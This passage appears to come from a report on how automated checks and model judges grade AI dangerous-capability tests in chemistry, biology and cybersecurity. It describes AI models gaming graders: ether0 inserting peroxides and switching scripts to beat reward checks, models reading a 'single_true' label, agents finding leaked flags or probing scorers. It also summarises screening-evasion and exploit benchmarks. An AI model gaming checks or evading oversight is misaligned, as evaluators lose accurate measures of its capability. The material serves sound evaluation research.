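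Another limitation of the check is that the tested model can overtake it. After about 46,000 training examples, ether0 reached 70 per cent on the task of predicting products, surpassing the program that checked its routes. A learned check becomes less useful as the tested model improves, because more of their disagreements are then the check's mistakes. This is a problem for dangerous-capability evaluations, where the answers that matter most come from the strongest models.

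Narayanan and colleagues trained a version of the Molecular Transformer from scratch on about 60,000 of the newer reactions, and it never exceeded 30 per cent. Retraining the checker on more relevant data is therefore not an easy fix when those data are scarce.

### A plan that passes and still fails

Suppose a model writes a better plan for making paracetamol. The plan gives every compound's full name, starts with 10.9 grams of 4-aminophenol, and has a sensible predicted yield of 13 grams of dry product. It also calls for running the reaction in three litres of water, cooling the mixture in ice and filtering off the crystals.

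All the checks pass. Each name converts to the right structure, each structure is valid, the predictor returns paracetamol, and 13 grams is below the maximum of 15.1. But ice-cold water dissolves roughly seven grams of paracetamol per litre, so three litres can hold about 21 grams, which is more than the reaction can make. The filter would therefore catch nothing. A trained chemist would boil off most of the water and cool the rest again, while a beginner would probably conclude that the reaction had failed.

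Designers could add a solubility check that this plan would fail, but the next plan might add the reagents in the wrong order or stop heating too soon. Each check covers one stated property, and a laboratory procedure depends on more properties than anyone is likely to list.

Software can verify more of a procedure if the equipment is known and the steps are machine-readable. ChemCrow sends its plans to a robotic laboratory whose software validates each procedure before a run. Bran and colleagues found that the predicted procedures often needed fixing at this stage because of problems such as too little solvent or an invalid purification step. A route planner had already supplied the chemistry, so its output alone was not enough to run an experiment. ChemCrow revised the procedures until they passed, and all four reported syntheses produced the intended compounds. This is encouraging, but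 four syntheses are too few to establish how often a validated procedure fails in the lab.

The software can also reject a correct plan. One industrial route to paracetamol starts from phenol and ends with a molecular rearrangement. If a predictor was trained on few such rearrangements, it may predict the wrong product, and a plan that factories have used fails the check. The same can happen to any correct plan whose route is unlike the predictor's training data, and dangerous-capability evaluations are partly meant to detect novel routes.

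A plan can fail a correct software check and still work. The yield calculation shows that the original plan's figure of 20 grams is wrong, but a chemist who followed the plan would still make paracetamol, only less of it. A rubric therefore has to state how much each property is worth, because a grader that fails the whole plan over one wrong number would underrate the model.

### Sequences and fragments

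A sequence comparison lines up a DNA or protein sequence with known ones and reports how much of it matches. It usually also estimates how many equally good matches would turn up by chance. A close match shows that the sequence resembles a known one, but not that it works.

A gene can closely match the original sequence and still fail to produce a working protein. For example, the gene for green fluorescent protein, which biologists use as a harmless marker, is 717 letters long. A single wrong letter can end the protein early and make it useless, yet the sequence would still match the original at 716 of 717 positions, or 99.9 per cent. A grader that accepted anything above 99 per cent would wrongly pass it.

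False fails arise because many DNA sequences encode the same protein. A model's gene for the glowing protein might be correct yet differ from the jellyfish gene at many positions. A grader that compares only the DNA letters would fail it. Translating both genes into protein first would show that they encode the same one.

An assembly simulation computes what a set of DNA fragments forms when their matching ends join. If words stood in for DNA, for example, "PARACE" and "CETAMOL" would join at their shared "CE" to form "PARACETAMOL". The program checks that the result exactly matches the target sequence, and it can also check that each fragment is within a manufacturer's length limits. These computations are exact, so a design that passes is correct in theory.

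The simulation does not show how the fragments behave in a tube. A real fragment can fold up on itself or contain manufacturing errors, and an end that resembles several others can join the wrong partner. Simulations that ignore these effects give false passes. Simulations can also give false fails, for example if the program requires a fixed overlap length and rejects a slightly shorter overlap that would have worked.

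Similar checks appear in sensitive tests of whether a model's designs would pass the screening that DNA manufacturers apply to orders. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* includes such a test among its three agentic evaluations, in which the model carries out multi-step tasks. So does SecureBio's assessment of OpenAI's newest flagship in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). SecureBio scores each response on the quality of the strategy and the success of the designed fragments. A version of Astra without refusal training averaged 0.728, almost the same as the 0.726 of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. One response was the first that SecureBio had seen earn full credit on both criteria, but expert reviewers had concerns about its efficiency and reliability, which left its practical feasibility uncertain. A response can earn full marks and still be doubtful in practice for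 the same reason as the paracetamol plan with too much water.

A grader also has to check each design against both criteria. *Section 2*, an outsider's summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, states that the model's designs could either assemble correctly or pass screening, but not reliably both. A grader that scored the two criteria on separate designs and averaged the results would overstate what the model can do.

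### When a model learns to satisfy the check

Training puts software checks under much more pressure than grading does. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and a program rewards the good ones, so any weakness in the program becomes something the model can learn to exploit. Narayanan and colleagues trained ether0 in this way on 640,730 chemistry problems. For most of the training, an answer $y$ earned:

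$$r(y) = \text{format}(y) \times \text{accuracy}(y)$$

Each factor is 1 or 0, so a correct molecule in the wrong format earned nothing.

Code could check about two thirds of the problems, sometimes with the help of a lookup. Grading nearly three in ten relied on a learned predictor of solubility or of reaction products. Narayanan and colleagues judged that no program was accurate enough for properties such as smell and toxicity, so they tested these with multiple-choice questions whose answers came from laboratory measurements.

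The model soon found answers that satisfied the checks but made little chemical sense. When a problem required a certain number of oxygen atoms, it inserted peroxides, often unstable compounds in which two oxygen atoms bond to each other. When it had to make a molecule more soluble, it added a chemical group that raised the predictor's estimate. Narayanan and colleagues tried to stop this with handwritten rules, learned models and a standard score for how drug-like a molecule is, but ether0 learned to exploit those too.

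A lookup worked, and Narayanan and colleagues found it essential. They took a large set of molecules, kept those with evidence that chemists had made them, and recorded every ring and every small neighbourhood of atoms. A new molecule passed only if all its rings and neighbourhoods were on record, and many answers in two of the tasks failed. Narayanan and colleagues also describe the check as relatively conservative, because a new ring fails even if its chemistry is sound. A check that is hard to cheat may for that reason under-rate original work.

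Even with this check, the model began to attach nitro groups, which are common in chemistry but which drug designers prefer to avoid. The researchers removed answers with nitro groups from part of the training data and later gave a bonus to correct answers without these groups.

Simple exact checks also helped to catch and measure a model judge's mistakes. A language model rated the quality of ether0's written reasoning, partly so that the researchers could discard reasoning that drifted into other languages. After the judge had filtered out Arabic characters, ether0 started to use Cyrillic ones. The researchers then added a pattern search that detects foreign scripts directly. A similar search showed that the judge had overlooked foreign characters in fewer than 0.1 per cent of cases.

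A model under evaluation has usually not trained against the grader's own software, so it would probably exploit that software less than a model that has. But Narayanan and colleagues have published ether0's reward code, and other developers may train models on similar checks. A high score on such a check could then partly reflect practice at passing it. Having a chemist read a random sample of the passing answers in full would help detect this.

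### Biology graders in the 2026 system cards

System cards, the reports companies publish with new models, show which of these checks developers trust. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped using a learned predictor as the standard of truth in one of its biology tests. The test had 550 tasks in which a model designed DNA to bind a particular protein. A program called BPNet predicted how strongly each design would bind, and OpenAI compared the result with that of a freely available design program. GPT-6 Astra beat the design program in 11.27 per cent of the tasks, far below the 90 per cent OpenAI had set as a sign of serious concern.

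OpenAI retired the test despite this clear result. A better score shows only that BPNet predicts stronger binding, and nobody had confirmed the binding in a laboratory. OpenAI expects it to become harder to tell whether a model has improved at biology or has learned to reproduce BPNet's mistakes.

Another retired test shows that a structure predictor can give high confidence scores to proteins that don't bind their target. In each task, the model received five candidate proteins and had to find those that bind a given target. The structure predictor AlphaFold 2 had given all five a confidence score of at least 0.8, but only one bound. A grader that accepted every candidate with such a score would have been wrong about four in five. OpenAI chose this ratio to reflect how rare true binders are, so it isn't a general error rate for AlphaFold 2.

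This test had a second flaw, which no check of the final answers would have revealed, because only the action log shows how a model reached its answer. OpenAI hadn't told the models how many of the five would bind, but when it read the transcripts, it found that some interim versions had inferred the number from a label in the test's software that included the words "single_true".

OpenAI now scores all four of its tests for the most severe biological threshold against laboratory measurements, most of them unpublished:

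| What the model predicts | How software scores it | Level of concern | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a viral shell package their contents | Rank correlation | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How changes to a human protein affect its function | Share of the variation explained | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Which animal viruses can enter which cells | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations will appear in a virus of bacteria | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

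The best results include those of a version of the model that doesn't refuse. In the first test, the model sees 5,000 sequences with their measured results and predicts the results for 1,100 more. A simple baseline from an openly available protein model scores 0.288. In the last test, the score falls as the model gives more probability to the mutations that occurred. The levels of concern are less exact than the scores, since OpenAI set them provisionally after internal discussion and surveys or advice from experts.

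Scoring against measured data avoids the problem with BPNet, because a model can't earn points by copying a predictor's mistakes. But software can score only variants that someone has already measured, so these tests have the model predict how existing variants behave instead of designing new ones. OpenAI acknowledges that its protein-function test is more constrained than open-ended design, and takes a low score as a sign that open-ended design, the more dangerous skill, is also limited. That seems reasonable, but a high score would be harder to interpret.

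Protein design has the same difficulty. SecureBio reports that two versions of Astra were the first models in its testing to generate "designable" proteins within the limits of the task. "Designable" usually means that a learned model predicts the sequence will fold into the intended shape, and confirming that prediction requires making the protein. SecureBio's test of whether agents can reproduce published biological AI models comes closer to an exact check, because the original papers report a performance to compare with. Astra reached 83 per cent of the published performance across six tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 69 per cent.

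Refusals can affect a grade more than any of these checks. OpenAI also runs four tests of laboratory knowledge for a lower threshold and counts every refusal as a success, so that safety training can't hide a capability. On one multiple-choice test with 60 questions, this raised Astra's score from 63.33 to 90.00 per cent (16 questions), moving it from below the expert baseline of 80 per cent to above it. For the two tests with open-ended answers, OpenAI describes the source of the questions and how human experts performed, but not who or what graded the answers.

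Anthropic's tests overlap with these. The table of contents of its 2025 report on Claude Opus 4.5 includes long virology tasks, DNA synthesis screening and computational biology. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer, said an RNA design task from May 2026 was the newest automated test it knew of for CB-2, Anthropic's higher threshold. An automated test can compare answers with measurements or score them with a predictor, and the two methods deserve different degrees of trust. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 bases its finding that the model falls short of CB-2 on the whole set of evaluations. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and did not improve on several weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for that model.

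OpenAI's automated tests include little chemistry. OpenAI considers biological threats potentially more severe and uses its biology tests as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category. The evidence on chemistry checks therefore comes mainly from research benchmarks and training projects such as ether0. Before using these checks to grade dangerous-capability tests, a developer would have to measure how often they pass wrong answers and fail correct ones on those tests.

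## What security software can verify

A security check can often make the claimed event happen, whereas chemistry software mostly calculates or predicts what would happen in a flask. If a model claims that a file will crash a program, the grader can open the file in that program and see whether it crashes. The program is the real software or an exact copy, so the result doesn't depend on a learned predictor.

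A grader can confirm that an attack works without understanding why. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe attacks that Anthropic's model wrote against the Linux operating system. They warn that they aren't experts on the part of Linux these attacks target and may have misunderstood some details. But they are very confident that the attacks work, because running the model's program gave them full control of the machine.

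One successful run proves that an attack is possible, but even a hundred failed runs don't rule it out, because another input or a longer attempt might have worked. Security checks therefore protect much better against overrating a model than against underrating it.

A harmless stand-in for the targets is a small program that a village library uses for its catalogue.

### A hidden string

In a capture-the-flag task, the designers hide a secret string, the flag, where only a successful intruder should be able to read it. For the library, this might be a file that only the librarian's account can open. The tested model submits a string, and software compares it with the flag. Nobody can guess a long random string, so a match shows that the model obtained the flag.

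Checking an agent's answer against the correct solution string, or flag, doesn't show whether the agent broke in, read the flag in a misplaced file or looked it up online. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested agents on Cybench, a set of challenges from past hacking competitions, and discovered that agents had found a flag someone accidentally left in a configuration file. Many of the challenges also have walkthroughs online, so an agent with web access might find the answer there. Designers can create a new flag for every run, which makes the flags in old walkthroughs useless. But a walkthrough still shows the method, and an agent can still read a new flag if someone leaves it in the wrong file.

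A missing flag is also ambiguous. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) usually limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per task so that it can compare results over time. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks under this limit. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth on every attempt, so the token limit, not a lack of skill, caused its earlier failures on that task. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, which describes AISI's practice, notes that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether a better-equipped agent would solve more tasks.

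### A confirmed crash

Many security flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory reserved for the data. If the library's program reserves space for a title of 40 letters and someone enters 60, the extra letters overwrite whatever comes next in memory. The program might crash, or it might keep running with corrupted data and seem fine.

A memory-error detector such as AddressSanitizer exposes these errors by adding checks to the program's memory accesses and surrounding each reserved area with a forbidden zone. If the program reads or writes in that zone, the detector stops it and reports where the error occurred.

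The detector has an excellent record. Carlini and colleagues sent the Firefox browser's developers 112 bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all proved real. They had also seen no false positives among the memory errors Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, a widely used video program.

But the detector reports only errors that an input triggers, so a thousand inputs without a report don't rule out an error on the next. It also can't detect logic bugs, where the code runs as written but doesn't do what its owner intended. If the library's program lets any reader cancel another reader's reservations, the detector reports nothing because no memory access goes wrong. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their near-perfect method of validation doesn't work for such bugs. Confirming one requires knowing what the program was supposed to do, so a judge that can read the documentation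 might help.

A real memory error may also be unimportant. One of the FFmpeg errors went unnoticed for 16 years, but Carlini and colleagues don't consider it critical because they think it would be hard to turn into a working attack. Reading the code can also make an error look less serious than it is. In another system, they might have expected a standard defence to block the attack, and only a working attack showed that the defence didn't apply.

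Software can measure part of this difference by grading what a crash would let an attacker do. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects and rates the worst crash on five tiers, from a basic crash to full control of the program. With one run on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, Opus 4.6 reached the first tier in 150 to 175 cases and the second about 100 times, with a single crash at the third. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at the first two tiers, a handful at the next two, and ten at the top. The tiers show that Mythos Preview could take full control of some programs and that Opus 4.6 could not. A simple count of crashes would miss this and make Mythos Preview look only two to four times as capable.

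Even when a model gains full control, what that shows depends on the test conditions. Anthropic also gave its models 50 known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine and five attempts at each. Mythos Preview wrote a working attack in 181 of the 250 trials, compared with two for Opus 4.6. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* points out that every trial began with a crash someone had already found, and that the setup removed the browser's sandbox, which normally contains an attack. A success therefore shows that the model can turn a known crash into control of an exposed component, but not that it can break into Firefox as people use it.

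None of these runs shows that an attack is new. A model may reproduce an attack that it saw in training, which is one reason Carlini and colleagues moved to unreported flaws. Checking that a flaw is new requires searching public records, which has the same weakness as looking up a chemical on a list. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), who writes for the security company VulnCheck, identified 18 published findings that the software's maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

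### From a real bug to a serious one

Anthropic used software, a model and human experts to confirm Mythos Preview's findings. Mythos Preview read a program's code to identify possible bugs, then ran the program to test for them. If a test confirmed a bug, Mythos Preview wrote a report with a demonstration and instructions for reproducing it. A second Mythos Preview agent then assessed whether the bug was real and interesting, a step meant to filter out valid but trivial bugs. Human specialists checked the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to the maintainers.

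The second agent resembles a model judge, but it is the same model as the author of the report and may have the same blind spots. The human reviews are therefore the better evidence of how reliable the earlier stages were. In 198 reports, the human experts agreed with the model's severity rating exactly in 89 per cent of cases and within one level in 98 per cent. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* calls this impressive but incomplete, since it doesn't reveal how often the model flagged sound code. Later reviews are less favourable on severity:

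| Findings | Who reviewed or rated them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 198 reports, April 2026 | Contractors | 89% had the same severity |
| 1,752 that the model rated high or critical, May 2026 | Mostly outside security firms | 90.6% were real; 62.4% were high or critical |
| 27 with an entry in the public CVE catalogue | Independent scorers and maintainers | 14 ratings differed, and 13 of those had been too high |
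| Findings in Anthropic's ledger with both ratings | Maintainers | 51.3% were high or critical, against 91.5% by the model's rating |

The May figures, from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), aren't consistent with the April figure holding for the larger group. If reviewers had agreed exactly with 89 per cent of the 1,752 ratings, at least 89 per cent of the bugs would have remained high or critical. Reviewers confirmed that severity for only 1,094, or 69 per cent of the 1,587 bugs that were real.

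Selection explains some of this overstatement. The May review covered only findings that the model had rated high or critical, so a reviewer could move a finding out of that group but never into it. The 27 findings in the CVE catalogue are similarly skewed, because the model had rated 23 of them high or critical and none low. Bugs that the model underrated were less likely to reach a reviewer. These figures therefore show that many of its highest ratings were too high, but they give little evidence of how often it missed a serious bug.

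Severity is hard to judge because it depends on facts outside the code. Help Net Security describes a flaw that the model rated critical and the maintainers rated low. An attacker would already have needed a privileged internal credential, and could then have reached only known workflows. A judge could consider such facts if the grader supplied them, but running the attack on a test machine wouldn't reveal them.

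Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) shows that by 2 November outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2 per cent as real. Those findings were only about 17 per cent of the 37,966 candidates its models had produced. The software company Echo warned, according to Help Net Security, that an earlier batch was unlikely to be a random sample. If Anthropic sends the most promising reports for review first, a smaller share of the rest may be real.

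The definition of "real" is also generous. It includes bugs already reported and bugs that maintainers won't fix, for example because users can't normally reach the faulty code. Maintainers may be stricter. Garrity cites the developer of curl, a common data transfer tool, who received five findings and accepted one as a vulnerability. Three were false positives and one was an ordinary bug. Anthropic itself regards the number of fixes, which had reached 629 by the same date, as a more reliable measure of impact, although fixes take time.

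A dangerous-capability evaluation should record whether a bug exists separately from how severe it is. If a single grade combined a confirmed crash with the model's own severity rating, readers could mistake that uncertain rating for something the software had verified.

### Counting steps in a simulated network

Capture-the-flag tasks and crash tests mostly measure one skill at a time. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a security benchmark built from whole scenarios, is based on the observation that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to carry out several in sequence or recover from their own mistakes. A flag hidden at the end of a long attack would test the whole sequence, but a model that failed only at the last step would get no credit.

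AISI avoids this by counting steps. Its simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates the whole attack would take a human about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a 2026 analysis of test budgets, groups the steps into nine milestones and counts each milestone a model reaches as progress.

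In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model was the first to complete the network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. If AISI had counted only complete attacks, Opus 4.6 would have scored zero despite getting halfway on average.

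Mythos Preview's attempts varied widely around the average. Three complete attempts account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, not far above Opus 4.6. The step count shows how far a typical attempt gets and the completion rate shows how often an attack succeeds, so neither can replace the other.

In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the network in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, two equally capable models could easily differ by three completions. But the newer version was also the first model to complete AISI's second network, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

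Cooling Tower also shows a weakness of counting steps in order. The network is meant to test attacks on industrial equipment, but the earlier version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT sections. AISI notes that this doesn't necessarily mean the model is bad at attacking industrial systems. A model stuck on an early step can't show whether it could complete later ones, so designers could start some attempts further along. The steps also differ in difficulty, so a model that completes 20 isn't necessarily twice as capable as one that completes ten.

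A complete run is still weaker evidence than a successful attack on a real company would be, because the simulated networks have no active defenders and models aren't penalized for setting off security alerts. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks it already had access to, but can't say how it would do against well-defended ones. Performance was also still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so a higher limit might produce higher scores.

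RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders. Its researchers saw one model build on progress a different model had made on the same target. An automatic step counter could count the first model's work as the second's unless the designers reset the network between attempts.

A model judge could explain the count by looking in the action log for signs that the tested model had followed the intended route, used something another model had left behind, or found a shortcut. It could also describe why an attempt stopped, since choosing a hopeless approach shows a different weakness from running out of tokens on the right one. Where a network has no defenders, a judge could point out noisy actions that a real security team would probably have noticed, though this would be an opinion, not a measurement.

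CAISI built a tool that uses a model to search old logs, and it found several cases of successful cheating on coding and security tests. Log review can also reveal broken tools, faulty tasks or a bad connection between the model and the test, any of which can make a capable model fail. CAISI expects this kind of analysis to become more valuable as evaluators ask how a model solved a task as well as whether it did. PentestJudge, which a later section discusses, is designed to judge logs of simulated intrusions.

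### Tests that reject correct work

A test suite is a set of small programs that run a piece of code and compare its behaviour with what the tests' author expected. If the library asks for a fix that accepts long titles, one test might enter a title of 60 letters and others might check that searching still works. A pass shows the code behaved as expected in those cases. A suite will pass some faulty code if it is too lenient and fail some correct code if it is too strict.

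SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real open-source projects. A model has to fix a problem without seeing the tests, and its solution counts only if every test passes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of the tasks. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team verified any problem they flagged. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the audited tasks.

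In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one suite imported a function whose name the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In 18.8 per cent, the tests covered features that the description hadn't requested. One description covered a single issue, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. A further 5.1 per cent had other faults.

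The 59.4 per cent applies only to the 138 tasks reviewed, which OpenAI chose because its o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts. A test that rejects correct solutions makes a task look hard, so this selection favoured tasks with such tests. The engineers found flaws in about 82 tasks, or 16.4 per cent of the benchmark's 500. The true share may be higher, because they didn't review the other 362.

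The selection also made lenient tests hard to find, because a model tends to pass a suite that accepts incomplete solutions, and the task then stays out of the sample. An audit of failures alone can show that a benchmark under-rates models, but it can't rule out that other tasks over-rate them.

Flawed tests can even reward memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned of the parameter from the project's later release notes. A model that had never seen those notes could write a good solution and still fail the tests.

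OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated these by running tests and reading the project's files, and a researcher made the final decision, identifying 200 tasks as broken (27.4 per cent). Five software engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken (34.1 per cent). Both percentages are of all 731 public tasks, and they would be too low if the filter missed broken tasks.

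The audit found errors in both directions. The engineers identified lenient tests as the most common issue in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, compared with 4.1 per cent in the agents' review. The agents were checking tests instead of grading answers, so this is indirect evidence about tool-calling judges. But it suggests that an agent with the right tools may still overlook what a check fails to cover.

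The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3 per cent on this benchmark. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, solving every sound task would give a score of only 70 per cent, so at least about ten percentage points must have come from broken tasks. Some of those solutions may be correct, since some broken tasks can still be solved, but the score alone doesn't show which.

Security tests can have the same faults. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that ExploitGym, a benchmark for writing attacks, unintentionally included impossible tasks. The specified flaw existed, but nobody could use it to break into the target. A model that correctly reported this would fail a check that accepts only a flag. Designers can reduce the risk by requiring at least one working solution for every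 task, though that would exclude attacks no human has managed yet.

METR also found that when OpenAI's agents attacked another company during this test, they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Agents may therefore target the software check itself, so designers need to protect its code and records as carefully as the flag.

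## ChemCrow-style agents as verifiers

A grader can run an attack on a test machine, but it can't run a synthesis plan without a laboratory. A chemistry judge therefore has to select and combine several partial checks. In 2023, Bran and colleagues built ChemCrow, in which a language model selects which chemistry tools to call. They designed it to carry out chemistry tasks, not to grade answers, but it is the obvious starting point for a tool-calling judge in chemistry.

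### Eighteen tools in a loop

ChemCrow ran on GPT-4, which at the time couldn't reliably multiply two five-digit numbers or turn a systematic chemical name into a structure. Bran and colleagues gave it 18 tools for such work. Some handle molecules, reactions or safety data, and others are general, such as web search, literature search and a Python interpreter. One lets the model send a question to a human when it is unsure how to continue, which could also be useful in a judge.

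GPT-4 starts with a list of the tools, a description of each and the input it expects. It then works in steps that have four parts:

| Part | Who supplies it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Thought | GPT-4 | The task needs the structure of paracetamol |
| Action | GPT-4 | Name converter |
| Action input | GPT-4 | "paracetamol" |
| Observation | The tool | `CC(=O)Nc1ccc(O)cc1` |

GPT-4 stops writing after the action input. An ordinary program then runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and GPT-4 continues with its next thought. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer.

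GPT-4 chose most of its tools freely, but two safety checks ran automatically whenever a user requested a synthesis. The first was the search of chemical-weapons lists described earlier, which stopped the run if it found a match. The second checked whether PubChem's hazard data classed the compound as explosive, and returned a warning or an error. In a task involving a molecule similar to a known explosive, it also stopped the run. ChemCrow therefore already combined a small fixed pipeline with an agent's free choice of tools.

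Bran and colleagues are less clear about how firmly the pipeline was fixed. They call the safety steps hard-coded but also describe them as instructions that the agent must follow. A developer who copied the design for grading would have to decide whether to enforce the steps in code, because a model sometimes ignores instructions.

### The experts and the evaluator disagree

Bran and colleagues worked with chemists to write 14 tasks, including planning syntheses, designing molecules and explaining reaction mechanisms. ChemCrow answered each task, as did plain GPT-4 prompted to act as an expert chemist.

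Four expert chemists scored the answers on the correctness of the chemistry, the quality of the reasoning and how fully the answer completed the task. They didn't know which system had written each answer, because the researchers shuffled the order and used a model to rewrite ChemCrow's output in the style of an ordinary assistant. EvaluatorGPT, a separate copy of GPT-4 with no tools, also graded the answers in the role of a teacher marking students' work.

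The experts preferred ChemCrow on all three measures, most clearly on the harder tasks. Plain GPT-4 did better only on easy tasks where it could rely on memory, such as the synthesis of paracetamol. EvaluatorGPT, by contrast, rated plain GPT-4 higher on average.

One task was to propose a synthesis of a known catalyst. ChemCrow proposed a single step, which the experts rated highly. Plain GPT-4 proposed a long series of steps, several of them unnecessary, that didn't lead to the catalyst. EvaluatorGPT gave GPT-4's answer the higher grade and praised it as "well-organized". Bran and colleagues conclude that a model that doesn't know enough to answer a question also doesn't know enough to grade the answers. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a judge like this would underrate the more capable system if the weaker one gave a wrong but more fluent answer.

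Missing knowledge may not be the whole explanation. EvaluatorGPT's prompt limited grading to whether an answer addressed the task and whether the overall thought process was correct, while the experts scored the chemistry separately. The evaluator was also the same model that wrote the plain answers, so it may have favoured its own style.

The experts also had better evidence than the model judge. Before grading anything, the researchers used the name converter OPSIN to turn the compound names in the answers into drawings, which often revealed that a compound's name didn't match the reaction that was supposed to produce it. In effect, the human graders had a one-step fixed pipeline that the model judge lacked.

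ChemCrow was the system under test in this experiment, not the judge. The result is a good reason to give judges evidence, but the study did not test whether EvaluatorGPT graded better with any of the 18 tools. The sample was also small, and the task that the explosive check stopped has no scores.

### Turning a solver into a verifier

Several parts of ChemCrow's design suit solving tasks but would produce bad grades, so a developer could not simply show it an answer and ask for a grade.

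A ChemCrow-style verifier first needs a different input. ChemCrow starts from a request, such as how to make paracetamol, and looks for a good way to meet it. A verifier has to start from the tested model's claims, such as that this route gives paracetamol, that 10.9 grams of 4-aminophenol is enough, or that the dry product weighs 20 grams. The verifier should put the plan's starting materials into the reaction predictor and check the predicted product. Comparing the plan with a route from the verifier's own planner would be too strict, just as matching it against a patented route would be.

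The verifier also has to look for evidence against each claim. A search for paracetamol and acetic anhydride would return many pages that support the plan as a whole but none that address the 20 grams. For each claim, the verifier needs to work out what result would show it to be false and then call a tool that could return that result. But an agent that only looks for faults will find some in any plan, and it could under-rate a capable answer by listing trivial ones. The verifier should therefore look for support too, and count a fault only against the claim it contradicts.

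ChemCrow continues when a lookup returns nothing. A verifier should instead leave the claim being checked unresolved until another check settles it, and its final report should list any claims still unresolved.

Guesses, such as those GPT-4 may add to ChemCrow's safety summaries, need similar care. A verifier should store them separately from tool verdicts, because a note marking a guess is easy to lose in a long grading run. *TMCS* (2026), a system for multi-part chemistry problems, runs the same validity checks on structures its model writes as a fallback as on structures from its tools, which catches malformed guesses but not valid structures that are the wrong answer.

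Finally, the automatic stop must be removed. It is sensible in an assistant that anyone can use, but a dangerous-capability evaluation is meant to grade the answers that would trigger it. A grader with this rule would stop on the most serious answers, and if its software recorded the missing grades as zero, the tested model would look safe. The verifier should record the match and continue, and only authorised staff should be able to read the results.

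None of these changes would make the model read its tools' output correctly. Bran and colleagues ran ChemCrow five times on a task about two catalysts, and its tools predicted the right products every time. In two of the runs, GPT-4 wrongly said that one product had a double bond and drew the wrong conclusion about the reaction.

### What the tools added in later tests

In *LabSafety Bench*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024) connected ChemCrow to two newer models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and found that its chemistry tools brought no significant improvement. The benchmark includes 632 text-only multiple-choice questions about laboratory safety and 404 written scenarios in which a model must identify hazards or predict what an unsafe action would lead to. With the tools, accuracy fell slightly on the text-only questions and rose slightly on the scenarios.

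Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall to retrieval. A short question that touches on several facts gives a search little context, while a scenario gives it more. They also tried a fixed design, in which the model had no choice and a program added two passages from safety manuals to every question. This lowered the accuracy of most models, including GPT-4o, possibly because accurate but general passages distracted the models from the details that mattered.

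This test has limited relevance to grading because ChemCrow was answering questions, not judging answers. Many of the questions are also about topics such as radiation, electricity and protective equipment, which software for molecules and reactions can't answer. GPT-4o scored 86.55 per cent in its best text-only setting without ChemCrow, which left little room for improvement.

The benchmark's own grader was a text-only judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, which decided whether each answer to a scenario covered the points on a list that experts had checked. Zhou and colleagues reviewed more than 200 of its decisions and found no mistakes. EvaluatorGPT had no such list. A judge may have little need for ChemCrow's tools if experts have already written down what a good answer contains.

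#### A biology agent that checks claims

The biology agent in *GeneAgent* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) already has several of the changes that ChemCrow would need. It uses GPT-4 to name the biological process that a set of genes shares and explain the answer. The agent then splits the answer into separate claims, looks up the genes in a selection of 18 databases, and labels each claim supported, partially supported or refuted. The researchers blocked the databases that the test sets came from so that the agent couldn't just look up the expected answer.

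GeneAgent checked 15,848 claims. It found 84 per cent supported, 1 per cent partially supported and 8 per cent refuted, and it reached no explicit decision on the other 7 per cent, or about 1,100 claims. If a grader counted the undecided claims as supported, the supported share would rise to 91 per cent.

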